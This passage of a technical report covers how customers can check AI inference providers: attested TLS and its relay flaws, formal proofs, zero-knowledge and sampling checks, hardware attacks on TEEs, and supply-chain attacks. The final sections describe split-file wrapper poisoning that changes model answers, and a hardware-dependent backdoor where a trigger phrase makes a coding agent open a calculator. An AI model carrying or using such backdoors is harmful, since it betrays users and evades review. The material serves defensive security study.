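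These arrangements cover research but not the public service. When OpenAI's employees start using a model in their daily work, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and from then on relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. Its public services have separate procedures for taking a model offline. The invoice agent is in a similar position to those deployed models because it cannot pay anyone without a connection to the payment service.

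### What an outsider can check

A customer usually cannot see the provider's firewall rules, bandwidth caps or approval records. It can test whether the gateway refuses a forbidden payment, but a refusal does not show that an administrator has no other way in. Remote attestation helps only where the boundary is part of the measured software, as with an image that has no remote login, so it does not cover a bandwidth cap on a router elsewhere in the provider's network.

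Outsiders therefore tend to assess what companies promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, which measures written commitments rather than the firewalls themselves. The LessWrong post disputes whether Anthropic's security meets the company's own standard, but readers cannot settle the question without seeing the systems. Outside investigators sometimes get closer to the systems after an incident. For example, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on OpenAI's July incident.

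OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require model developers, inference providers and the businesses that deploy models to secure the systems they control. An inspector with access to those systems could check their boundaries directly, at least on the day of the visit.

The customer can also set some limits itself. For example, it can have its bank refuse payments above 4,000 euros or to unlisted accounts. These limits hold even if the provider is dishonest or an intruder controls the agent, as long as neither can change the bank's settings, and the customer can rely on them without knowing which model is running. They don't protect the invoices, which the provider has already received.

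## What formal analysis and mathematical proof add

A proof covers every case in a mathematical model of the system, not only the cases that someone tested. Anyone with the right skills can check a published proof, whereas a customer cannot inspect the provider's firewall. The proof does not rule out failures that the model leaves out, such as a chip that leaks its keys.

### Diverting an attested connection

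The customer's software connects to the provider over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence to the connection. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden has led a series of analyses of these protocols with ProVerif, a tool that searches a model of a protocol for attacks and can prove that there are none.

In ordinary TLS, a certificate ties the server's key to a name, such as the provider's web address. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) examined two designs that send attestation evidence in place of the certificate. The evidence identifies the software but not the owner of the machine. Sardar noted in slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source conference, that the measurement also omits the server's name.

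An attacker who controls the network can therefore divert the customer to any machine in the world that runs the same software in a genuine TEE. This diversion does little harm while that TEE is secure, because the approved software still protects the invoices. But if the attacker has broken into that TEE, its evidence still passes verification and the attacker can read everything, so one compromised TEE anywhere endangers every connection that relies on such a protocol.

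Sending an ordinary certificate along with the evidence stops outsiders from diverting connections, because they lack the provider's private key, but the provider can still divert them by installing its certificate on another machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes evidence that also proves which organisation a machine belongs to. The invoice customer could then insist on a machine that belongs to the cloud host, where the provider's staff would find it harder to tamper with the hardware.

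### Seven ways to bind evidence to a connection

Evidence can come from the right machine while the connection ends somewhere else, as in the relay attack described earlier. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested seven choices of what to put in the report's free field to prevent this. The full paper appeared at ESORICS 2026, a computer security conference.

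A TLS connection starts with a handshake:

1. The client sends a random number and its half of a key exchange.
2. The server replies with its own half. Both sides can now compute a shared secret and, from it, a key that encrypts the rest of the handshake.
3. The server sends its certificate, a signature made with its private key, and a closing message called Finished.
4. Both sides compute the application key, which will encrypt the invoices. It depends on the shared secret and on every message up to and including Finished.

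Suppose the customer accepts evidence *e* on a connection with secret *x*, and the attested machine produced *e* on a connection with secret *y*. A sound binding guarantees that these are the same connection:

accept(*e*, *x*) ∧ produce(*e*, *y*) ⇒ *x* = *y*

In a relay attack, the customer shares *x* with the attacker and the machine shares *y* with the attacker, so *x* and *y* differ. The researchers checked this condition for the shared secret, the handshake key and the application key.

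| Content of the free field | Shared secret | Handshake key | Application key | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Client's TLS random number | Fails | Fails | Fails | Meta (earlier design) |
| 2. Separate random number for attestation | Fails | Fails | Fails | |
| 3. Early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | Holds | Fails | Fails | |
| 4. Server's public key | Fails | Fails | Fails | |
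| 5. Items 2 and 3 | Holds | Fails | Fails | |
| 6. Items 2 and 4 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Edgeless Systems Contrast, Cocos AI, an industry prototype, Meta (updated design) |
| 7. Items 2, 3 and 4 | Holds | Fails | Fails | A proposed internet standard, since withdrawn |
| The researchers' own proposal | Holds | Holds | Fails | |

The application key matters most because it protects the invoices. None of the choices binds the evidence to that key, because these designs send the evidence before the Finished message, when the key does not exist yet.

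An earlier section described Choice 6, a random number plus the server's key, as the standard defence. It fails if an attacker has the server's private key. The attacker accepts the customer's connection, opens another to the genuine machine and passes on the customer's random number. The machine returns evidence containing that number and its own public key. The attacker forwards the evidence, signs the customer's handshake with the stolen key and reads the invoices.

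How serious this is depends on how an attacker could get the key. *TEE Anchor* assumes that a key can leak from a TEE only through a physical attack. *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) disagrees, because ordinary software inside the virtual machine usually generates this key. A software bug or weak random numbers could therefore expose it. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for example, could return poor random numbers while reporting success. OpenCVE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity, but classes the attack as complex and as requiring local access. The threat is thus real for a customer who distrusts the cloud host, but much smaller for one worried only about outsiders on the network.

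The flaw has been in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697 since March 2026. Cocos AI and Privasys, two makers of confidential-computing software, have since moved to a different design, and the industry prototype's maintainers shut it down in July. As of 26 November, Sardar and colleagues still listed two systems as vulnerable: Contrast and Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp. Contrast offers an optional workaround, but its users have to trust Edgeless Systems for the list of permitted hardware. According to the abstract of *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the relay attacks.

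The same draft lists 20 published vulnerabilities with severity scores of up to 9.6. That total overstates the case against the protocol because it includes flaws in nearby code, such as Contrast's container policies, that a different handshake would not have fixed.

### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar's group prefers to attest after step 4. The client sends a random number over the finished connection, and the server returns evidence tied to that connection's secrets. A stolen signing key would no longer be enough for an attack, because the genuine machine's evidence would be tied to the secrets of its connection with the attacker, not the client's connection. This adds one round trip, and the client can repeat the check later without reconnecting.

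*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes another approach, TLSLatch, which attests the server's half of the key exchange. Like AEGIS, it holds back private data until the evidence passes. To get past it, an attacker would need the secret behind the server's half of the exchange, not just the signing key.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, has a working group called SEAT for this problem, but the group has not chosen a protocol. IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* lists one adopted document, a September 2026 draft on security goals and use cases, while two rival protocols remain proposals. In March, *Early Attestation at SEAT, IETF-125*, by Sheffer, Fossati and colleagues, argued that the revised version of their protocol, which attests during the handshake, now met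 the group's charter. IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* records Sardar's objection that it still changed how TLS derives its keys.

Sardar has a stake in this dispute. Slides from the IETF (2026) show that he asked the group to adopt the rival proposal, which attests after the handshake. But Cocos AI and Privasys confirmed the flaw in their own products, so the central finding does not depend only on his account.

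### Releasing a secret first

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that a better order of steps avoids the problem. The operator releases a secret only to attested machines, as a key broker does, and then uses it to set up the private connection. An ordinary server in the middle never receives the secret, so it cannot authenticate. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells software that works this way.

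This stops the simple relay if only the genuine machine receives the secret. But the sender has to encrypt the secret with a key taken from the machine's evidence, so an attacker who has stolen the matching private key can decrypt it too. The binding problem now arises at delivery, where it is easier to manage because delivery is rare and can use a new key each time.

The argument is weaker against diversion. Van Lare writes that an impostor machine with identical software would never get the secret "because it could not attest". In the diversion attack, though, the impostor is a genuine TEE running the approved software, so it can attest. The operator also has to check that the machine is on a list of the operator's own machines. If many machines share one secret, breaking into any one of them exposes the connections of all the others.

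Van Lare also presents Sardar's work as support for this approach, but Sardar recommends the reverse order, attesting after the connection has its keys. The approach suits a model owner who runs a key broker and knows which machines should receive the weights. It helps the invoice customer less if the provider keeps the list of those machines.

### Proofs about the software

Even when the attested connection is perfect, the software that receives the invoices might copy them into a log. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) presents Confine, a project that tries to rule this out by proof. ZDR stands for zero data retention, a provider's promise not to keep customers' data. Kang's group had earlier audited six attested AI services and found that passing the checks did not establish that a service performed the computation the user had approved.

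Confine consists of an inference service, Verity, and a proof about its behavior. Verity is designed for verification and runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights. The proof establishes that each successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the encrypted channel of the customer who asked. It also covers how the service reuses private memory.

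That last point goes beyond ordinary memory safety, which only prevents a program from reading outside its own memory. Suppose Alice's medical question leaves entries in the key-value cache and the service then reuses that memory for Bob. If a bug makes the model read Alice's old entries, every read is within bounds, but Bob's answer may depend on her illness.

Bastion, the other part, uses llama2.c, a deliberately small inference engine written in C, without changing it. Kang's group and the company Intrinsic Technologies proved that the compiled program cannot create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private pipe, a channel to another program. Because the proof concerns the compiled program, a customer can match that program to an attested measurement without trusting the compiler.

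Bastion's proof applies to any weights in the Llama-2-7B layout, so its privacy guarantee still holds if someone swaps in malicious weights. For the same reason, the proof cannot show that the answer came from the right model. The program that reads the answer from the pipe must also handle it properly. Verity covers both the model and the delivery of the answer, but it requires a purpose-built service.

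Both designs assume that the TEE works and that the customer's software checks the evidence before sending anything. They also cover only explicitly stated properties.

Proofs for production engines are a long way off. The example's model has 117 times as many weights as Verity's and ten times as many as Bastion's. An engine such as vLLM is also far larger than llama2.c, handles many customers' requests at once and splits the work over several GPUs. Each of these features adds a way for data to pass from one customer to another, and a proof would have to cover them all.

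### Proofs about the computation

A zero-knowledge proof of inference takes a different approach. It shows that an answer follows from certain weights without revealing them and without relying on a TEE. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, outline the procedure:

1. The provider publishes the model's architecture (its layers and their sizes) and a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them.
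2. The customer sends a prompt *x*.
3. The provider returns an answer *y* and a proof.
4. The customer's software accepts if the proof shows that weights matching the commitment, in the published architecture, turn *x* into *y*.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose the provider says that *C* is the product of two large matrices *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and columns. Multiplying them again takes about *n*³ steps. The customer can instead choose a random list of numbers *r* and check that

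*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

Using a random vector *r* to check a claimed product *C* of two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 3*n*² multiplications, and a wrong *C* almost never passes. When *n* is 8,192, that is about 2,700 times fewer multiplications than recomputing the product the standard way. Proof systems apply related checks to committed values that the customer never sees. The provider has to commit to its intermediate results before it learns *r*, so it cannot adjust them to fit.

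Checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one takes a lot. Gong and colleagues cite zkLLM, which takes almost 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the time as up to 15 minutes for a single token.

A newer system, FlashProve, is much faster. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports a proving time per GPU of about 71 to 93 times the prefill time (the time the model takes to read the prompt) on an ordinary server with eight H100s. A prompt that takes one second to read would therefore need more than a minute of proving.

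FlashProve and its predecessors also prove a slightly different computation from the one the provider runs. They use integer arithmetic, while real servers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. On a long answer the results can diverge, and an honest provider may then be unable to produce a proof.

Song's FlashProve-Next leaves the server as it is. The server records intermediate results as it works, and a background program later proves that a random sample of them is correct within the rounding error that each operation allows. If a fraction *σ* of the work is bad, *k* samples all miss it with probability

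(1 − *σ*)^*k*

Song allows for a provider that tries up to 2⁶⁴ times to get a sample that misses its bad work, and limits the provider's overall chance of success to less than 2⁻⁴⁰. If half the work is bad, this takes 105 samples in each of three groups of checks, or 315 in total. Catching a provider that cheats on a tenth of the work takes 2,073 samples in total and 6.6 times as much computation for proving.

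The default threshold is one half, which catches some kinds of cheating better than others. Serving the 8-bit model instead of the 16-bit one affects every large multiplication, so the proof should fail. But a provider could replace just under half the words of every answer and still pass. For the invoice agent, changing one word from "reject" to "approve" is enough to cause harm, and Song excludes such small changes from the guarantee. Song also estimates that one unusual trick could avoid about 70% of the work of reading a prompt while staying within the limits.

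The prototype took 450 seconds on a GPU to prove an answer from Qwen3-0.6B, using a weaker setting with 153 samples. Song has not yet proved that this faster version keeps the weights hidden. The proof assistant Lean has checked important parts of the design's mathematics, so the main obstacles are computing time and the permissive threshold.

Neither kind of proof keeps the invoices private, because the provider still reads every prompt. The zero-knowledge property hides the provider's weights from the customer.

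### A valid proof for a hollow model

Gong and colleagues show that a provider can satisfy a zero-knowledge proof with a model that does far less work than its size suggests. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, adds something to its input in two steps:

*X*′ = *X* + *H W*ₒ  and then  *X*″ = *X*′ + *F W*₂

Here *H* and *F* are the results of the layer's main calculations, and *W*ₒ and *W*₂ are weights. In the simplest case, both sets of weights are zero and the layer returns its input unchanged. A provider could advertise a secret model with 80 layers, fill 40 of them with such "ghost weights" and skip those 40 when answering customers. If someone asks for a proof, the provider runs all 80 layers. The proof is valid because the full model gives exactly the same answer. A related trick makes layers look wider than they are.

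The cryptography works as intended here, tying the answer to the committed weights, but the customer has no way of knowing whether those weights are any good. Benchmarks might expose a model that performs poorly for its advertised size, though Gong and colleagues did not test this.

The attack works only if the weights are secret. In the invoice example the model is public, so the customer or an auditor can check the commitment against the weights the developer released. For a secret model, someone the customer trusts would have to inspect the weights.

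### Running samples again

When the weights are public, running the model again takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. In TOPLOC, the provider sends a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate results, and the checker compares it with its own run. DiFR includes a check that repeats the random word choices with the same seed, the number that determines them, and measures how far the results differ. Random word choice normally makes a reviewer's job harder, but this check removes that obstacle as long as the provider reveals the seed.

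Each check takes about as much computation as an ordinary answer, and the customer doesn't need many. If the provider serves the 8-bit model for one request in ten, the chance that 50 random checks include at least one such request is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. But as Song notes, the checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed, which customers of a closed model never have.

Jin and colleagues' AFTUNE system applies the same idea to secret models. The provider runs the model on ordinary GPUs, saves the intermediate results at the boundaries between blocks of layers, and sends the customer hashes of them. Later the customer picks a block, and a TEE on the provider's processor reruns it. The TEE reports whether the results match within a rounding tolerance, without releasing the weights. AFTUNE can check fine-tuning (further training on a customer's data) in the same way.

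The TEE has to hold only one block at a time, so the model can be much larger than the protected memory. Checking only a sample of blocks again means that tampering can be missed. If a model has 20 blocks and the provider tampers with one of them, a single random check has a 5% chance of catching it. Checking one random block on each of 60 tampered requests raises the chance of catching it at least once to about 95%. The customer has to keep its choice of block secret until the provider has sent the hashes.

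### What the customer still has to trust

| Approach | What it can show | What must be correct or honest | Can the provider read the invoices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested TLS | The machine at the other end started approved software | The chip and its maker, the binding to the connection, the software | Not if the TEE holds |
| Confine | The approved software also handles data as specified | The chip and its maker, the specification and the proof's model | Not if the TEE holds |
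| Full zero-knowledge proof | The answer follows from the committed weights | The cryptography and, for a secret model, whoever vouches for the weights | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | More than a set share of the work followed the committed model | The cryptography, the thresholds and the rounding limits | Yes |
| TOPLOC and DiFR | Sampled answers fit the known model | Whoever runs the model again | Yes |
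| AFTUNE | Sampled blocks fit the committed model | The processor's TEE and the published hash of the original model | Yes |

With an open-weight model, the customer could combine approaches by relying on an attested service to keep real invoices private and sending made-up invoices through the same service for an auditor to rerun. The auditor would then catch a switch to the 8-bit model even if the TEE had failed, as long as the service could not distinguish the made-up invoices from real ones.

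## Laboratory tests of cost and resistance to attack

Many of the guarantees described so far depend on a working TEE, and a provider will be reluctant to turn on any check that slows its service much. Researchers and vendors have run laboratory tests on particular chips and models to measure how well these controls resist attack and how much they slow a service.

### Hashing a model on a processor and on a GPU

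*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, an older language model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on a processor, depending on the hash function. The model took up 8.6 GB in the tests, so the slowest function handled about 0.33 GB per second. At that speed, hashing the 140 GB in the invoice example would take seven minutes. A provider could accept that delay at an occasional restart, but not if it wanted to check the weights every few minutes.

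Sentry does the hashing on the GPU, up to 269 times faster. Most of the gain comes from hashing in parallel. Each step of an ordinary hash function needs the result of the one before, so extra processor cores don't help. Sentry instead builds a Merkle tree, cutting the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashing many of them at the same time. GPT2-XL has about a million such blocks, enough to keep thousands of GPU threads busy. The weights have to be in GPU memory anyway, so Sentry can also check models that load from storage to the GPU without passing through the processor's memory.

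The 269-fold gain is the best case, measured with the hash function SHA3 on an RTX A6000 workstation GPU. Recent Intel and AMD processors have built-in instructions for SHA-256, the usual choice for model signatures, so the gain for SHA-256 on the same GPU was only 1.1 to 30 times. On an A100 data-centre GPU, it reached 52 times for GPT2-XL. The gap is also wider because Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry with sequential hashing on a 64-core processor, which could have hashed a Merkle tree in parallel too.

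Memory matters as much as speed. One version of Sentry first copies all the layers into a single continuous block, so it needs free memory equal to the model's size. In the invoice example, two 80 GB GPUs hold 140 GB of weights and have 20 GB left, so this version could not run. Another version hashes each layer in place. For GPT2-XL it needed 54 MB, about 0.6% of the model's size, and it was the fastest version in most tests.

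The largest model Gan and Ghodsi tested was GPT2-XL, which fits on one GPU, so the speed for a 140 GB model split across several GPUs is unknown. They also assume that the machine doing the check can be trusted and that any tampering happens before the weights reach GPU memory. The developer would have to sign Sentry's own root hash, because Sentry builds a different hash tree and its root doesn't match the manifest's e4d9. Signing takes about 9 milliseconds, but Sentry copies the private key into GPU memory to do it. A developer who keeps the key in a security device would instead have to send the finished hash to that device for signing.

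Sentry also reduces the time spent checking training data, which it hashes as the training program loads it. With small batches, checking an image dataset took 41% of the total loading time on a processor and 13% with Sentry. For a text dataset, the share fell from 76% to 5%.

### What confidential mode costs

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* compares how fast a Blackwell server runs with confidential computing on and off. The test ran Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model with 397 billion 8-bit weights, on an HGX B300, a system with up to eight GPUs. The SGLang inference server ran inside a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. Each answer was 1,024 tokens long. The table gives the loss in output per GPU.

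| Requests at once | Prompts of 1,024 tokens | Prompts of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Only two of these fourteen settings reached the 98% of normal performance that NVIDIA advertises. In the worst one, a provider would need about 8% more GPUs to produce the same output. This overhead is still small compared with that of zero-knowledge proofs.

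Encryption adds overhead in two ways. It delays each piece of work that the processor sends to the GPU. The slowdown is the delay divided by the time the GPU then spends on the work, so a delay of 5 microseconds adds 5% to a task of 100 microseconds but only 1% to a task of 500. Encryption also reduces the amount of data that the link between the processor and the GPU can carry per second.

Longer prompts give the GPU more work per command, which fits the smaller losses in the right-hand column at 16 or more requests. The extra work per command does not explain why the loss with short prompts grew as the number of requests rose to 128, since larger batches also give the GPU more work per command.

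NVIDIA sells this hardware and chose the settings, so an independent test would be better evidence. It also used software tuned for confidential mode, including a change to SGLang that lets the server copy finished tokens back to the processor without delaying the next step. A provider with an older version could lose more performance. The figures cover steady operation, so they exclude the time needed to load the weights over the encrypted link. The wait for the first token matters for an agent that reads long invoices, but NVIDIA lists it among its measurements without giving results.

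These results do not carry over to the older Hopper GPUs. The PAL\*M overhead mentioned earlier for an H100 comes from its extra evidence, not from confidential mode itself.

### Two gaps in memory encryption

A server's main memory sits on modules that plug into the motherboard, so data leaves the processor chip every time the processor writes to it. In a TEE, the processor encrypts the data first. If *K* is the secret key, *a* the address and *m* the data, the module stores

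*c* = E(*K*, *a*, *m*)

Current Intel and AMD servers use no other inputs in this calculation. The encryption is therefore deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same *c*. Someone who records the traffic cannot decrypt it directly but can see when a value repeats. If a program handles only a few possible values, and their order depends on a secret key, those repetitions can reveal the key.

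The other gap is the lack of replay protection, or freshness. An old *c* remains valid at its address, so if a new value never reaches the module, the processor reads the old one and decrypts it normally. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

A version number *v* that goes up with every write would close both gaps:

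*c* = E(*K*, *a*, *v*, *m*)

If the processor used version numbers when encrypting memory, the same data would look different each time, and an old value would no longer match the current version. But the processor has to keep all the version numbers where an attacker cannot reset them to earlier values, which takes up space and slows memory down. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that Intel's earlier protection for PCs had stronger encryption but covered at most 512 MB. Intel moved to deterministic encryption on servers to cover up to 1 TB.

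The H100's memory is inside the chip's package and is harder to attack, but that does not help much if an attacker can compromise the processor that attests to the state of the rest of the machine.

### Forging evidence with a stolen key

In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that exploits deterministic encryption. The attacker places a small circuit board, called an interposer, between one memory module and its slot, and records the encrypted traffic. The attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system. The researchers built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier researchers had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes.

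The TEE.fail attack works on servers with DDR5, the current type of memory. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. AMD's Zen 5 server processors are also vulnerable. They have a feature that stops a dishonest host's software from reading the encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop a device attached to the memory itself.

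Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestation keys, even though Intel's own checks rated the machine as fully up to date. Anyone with this key can use any computer, even one without a TEE, to sign a report containing any measurements. The customer's random number and channel key offer no protection, because the forger can put the correct values into the report. A dishonest provider could claim to run the 16-bit model in a TEE while running the 8-bit one on an ordinary server and reading every invoice. Intel could revoke that processor's certificate, but only after someone discovered the theft.

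The forgery also undermines the GPU's evidence. Normally, the customer relies on the driver in the measured virtual machine to connect the two chips. Once the processor's report is forged, nothing shows which GPU the machine is using. Chuang and colleagues presented genuine NVIDIA evidence from a different computer as their own. Two applications built on Dstack, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection.

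On AMD's processors, the researchers recovered a signing key that a standard encryption library was using inside a protected virtual machine. The attack therefore also threatens the secrets of ordinary programs, such as the invoice agent's payment credential, and better protection for attestation keys alone would not fix this. In another test, the researchers took a key directly from a program on Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all share one master key. Breaking into a single machine gave them that master key. Dstack's key service has the same weakness in the version where every server holds a full copy of the root key.

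### Replaying old memory

DDRop, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, exploits the lack of freshness. Its interposer drops selected writes, so the processor continues with old data. The parts cost $159, not counting development and assembly. The attacker must control the host's software and have brief physical access to the machine once, to install the interposer. After that, the attack runs entirely from software.

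Earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe memory traffic, and they had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. DDRop runs at full speed. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers call it the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks only read data from such systems.

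DDRop affects Intel TDX, Intel's server version of SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP on systems with DDR5 memory. On TDX, where the results are most serious, De Meulemeester and colleagues could switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form and then restore the original state. The victim's attestation still looked normal. Each attempt to switch on debug mode had a 50% chance of success, so an attacker who can retry will soon succeed.

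They also started their own virtual machine and gave it the launch measurement of an approved one. In the invoice example, a server that copies every invoice could pass as the approved inference server. Unlike TEE.fail, this attack needs no stolen key, because the processor signs the false measurement.

TDX has an optional mode with stronger integrity checks. This mode prevents the attack on another customer's machine but not the false measurement, so a cautious customer should ask for it but not treat it as a complete defence.

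### What the vendors replied

Intel and AMD both treat physical attacks of this kind as out of scope. In its announcement on TEE.fail, Intel repeated the position it took on two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. It had responded to WireTap by saying that its memory encryption gives "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. Before DDRop became public, the security company Fortanix told Intel about a possible replay attack with an interposer, which Intel also ruled out of scope.

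AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about another attack that requires access to the motherboard. But AMD has sometimes fixed a physical attack that it considers out of scope. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one such attack on AMD's security processor and lists updates from December 2025 that counter it. Firmware is easy to replace, but the memory encryption is part of the chip. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the encryption on its existing processors.

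De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. The vendors' documents exclude physical attacks, so the companies have not contradicted themselves. But a customer who buys a TEE for protection from the cloud host gets much less of it if the host is willing to open the server.

### Attacks from the host's software

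Some recent attacks on AMD SEV-SNP don't require opening the server. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, an attack described in a 2026 USENIX Security paper, exploits flaws in how AMD's processors set up the routes to memory at startup. A malicious host can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. The attack succeeded every time and needed no code inside the victim's virtual machine.

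XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a related attack from September. SEV-SNP uses a table to record which virtual machine owns each part of memory. Mior prevents the security processor from setting up this table properly, although the processor's own checks still pass. The attacker gains much the same powers as with Fabricked.

| Attack | Access | Equipment | Demonstrated on | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
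| TEE.fail | Memory slot and operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Forged Intel evidence, stolen keys |
| DDRop | One brief visit and the host's software | $159 in parts | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | On TDX, another customer's data and false measurements |
| Fabricked | The host's software | None | AMD SEV-SNP | Access to memory, forged evidence |
| Mior | The host's software | None | AMD SEV-SNP | Access to memory, forged evidence |

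Customers who distrust the cloud host's administrators have more reason to worry about the two software attacks, because locks and cameras do not stop them. But the flaws behind these attacks may be easier to fix. If AMD can correct such a flaw in firmware, verifiers can reject machines without the update.

### What changes in a guarded data centre

TEE.fail and DDRop show that the attacks work on current processors with cheap equipment. They don't show how often someone could get into a guarded data centre, install a board and leave unnoticed, because the researchers worked on machines they controlled, with no guards, cameras or colleagues to avoid. A TEE in a well-run data centre can therefore still protect a customer who mainly fears outside hackers.

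Guards are less useful against people who are allowed in. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement. KU Leuven (2025) makes a similar point about Battering RAM, an attack on an older type of memory, and adds that the attack can be carried out without leaving a trace.

Guards at one site also cannot stop an attacker from using TEE.fail elsewhere. The attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to forge evidence that the server is an approved machine. A verifier that accepts any genuine Intel processor will accept the forgery. This makes the diversion attacks in the previous section more practical, since they need just one compromised TEE.

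Chuang and colleagues recommend checking where a machine is, or accepting only listed processors known to be in secure places. Several blockchain projects are introducing such checks, which they need urgently because they often let anyone join with a machine at any location. With a list, a key from the attacker's own server would be useless. The list shifts some trust back to whoever compiles it and to the staff of the listed data centres.

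In the invoice example, the provider has a reason to serve the cheaper model, but it rents its machines and cannot easily reach the memory modules. A physical attack would need help from someone on the cloud host's staff, who gain nothing from the switch. If the provider owned the building, the customer would lose this protection.

### An honest model in a dishonest wrapper

Signatures have limits even when no one attacks the hardware. Model weights usually run inside a wrapper, a program that turns the user's request into a prompt and may edit the model's answer before anyone sees it. The wrapper takes its settings from a configuration file. Developers often copy the wrapper and its configuration file from public sites, and they may check the signature on the weights without checking these small text files.

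Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested what a malicious developer could do with only the wrapper and the configuration file. They compared four cases: both files clean, a trigger only in the configuration file, a trigger only in the wrapper, and a trigger split between the two. A trigger in a single file worked, but a reviewer could easily find it by reading the file. In the split version, the wrapper contained a harmless-looking marker and the configuration file contained only hashes. The wrapper changed the answer only when the marker and hashes matched, so a reviewer had to examine both files together to understand what they did.

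The test covered fifteen open and closed models, some of which also handle images. The wrapper changed the output whenever both conditions held and otherwise passed the answer through unaltered. The wrapper is ordinary program code, so its reliability is little evidence about the models themselves. It changes the answer after the model has finished, so no safety training could prevent the change. In the invoice example, such a wrapper could turn "reject" into "approve" for one supplier while the signature on the weights remained valid.

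The design needs a secret key that the attacker leaves out of the published files, so someone must supply it on the machine that runs the wrapper. An attacker who can only upload files would therefore need an accomplice or some influence over the victim's settings. A simpler trigger would avoid this requirement but be easier to find.

Arif and colleagues examined several defences, including scanners for each kind of file and signing with Sigstore. Signing can help if it covers the wrapper and the configuration file as well as the weights, but wrappers often come from a different place. As with altered weights, the user has to check who signed. Arif and colleagues propose an additional program that verifies the wrapper and records its behaviour as the model runs. Remote attestation can also cover the wrapper, though someone would still have to read the wrapper itself.

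### The same weights on two chips

A model can behave differently on different hardware even when every file is identical. The security company CertiK demonstrated this in *Weight2Shell*, published on 25 November 2026. Its researchers typed "hello Mr Andersen" into OpenAI's Codex, which was using a model they had made. When the model ran on a Mac, the computer's calculator opened. When it ran on an NVIDIA A100, the agent replied politely and did nothing else. The weight files on the two machines had the same SHA-256 hashes, and the model's code did not check which device it was on.

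The cause is a difference in arithmetic. The weights use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent numbers below its normal range, down to 2⁻¹³³, but some software treats such tiny numbers as zero. CertiK doubled 4,096 values, each either 2⁻¹³⁰ or −2⁻¹³⁰, on both machines. The A100 returned the correct result, 2⁻¹²⁹ or −2⁻¹²⁹, every time, while the Mac always returned zero.

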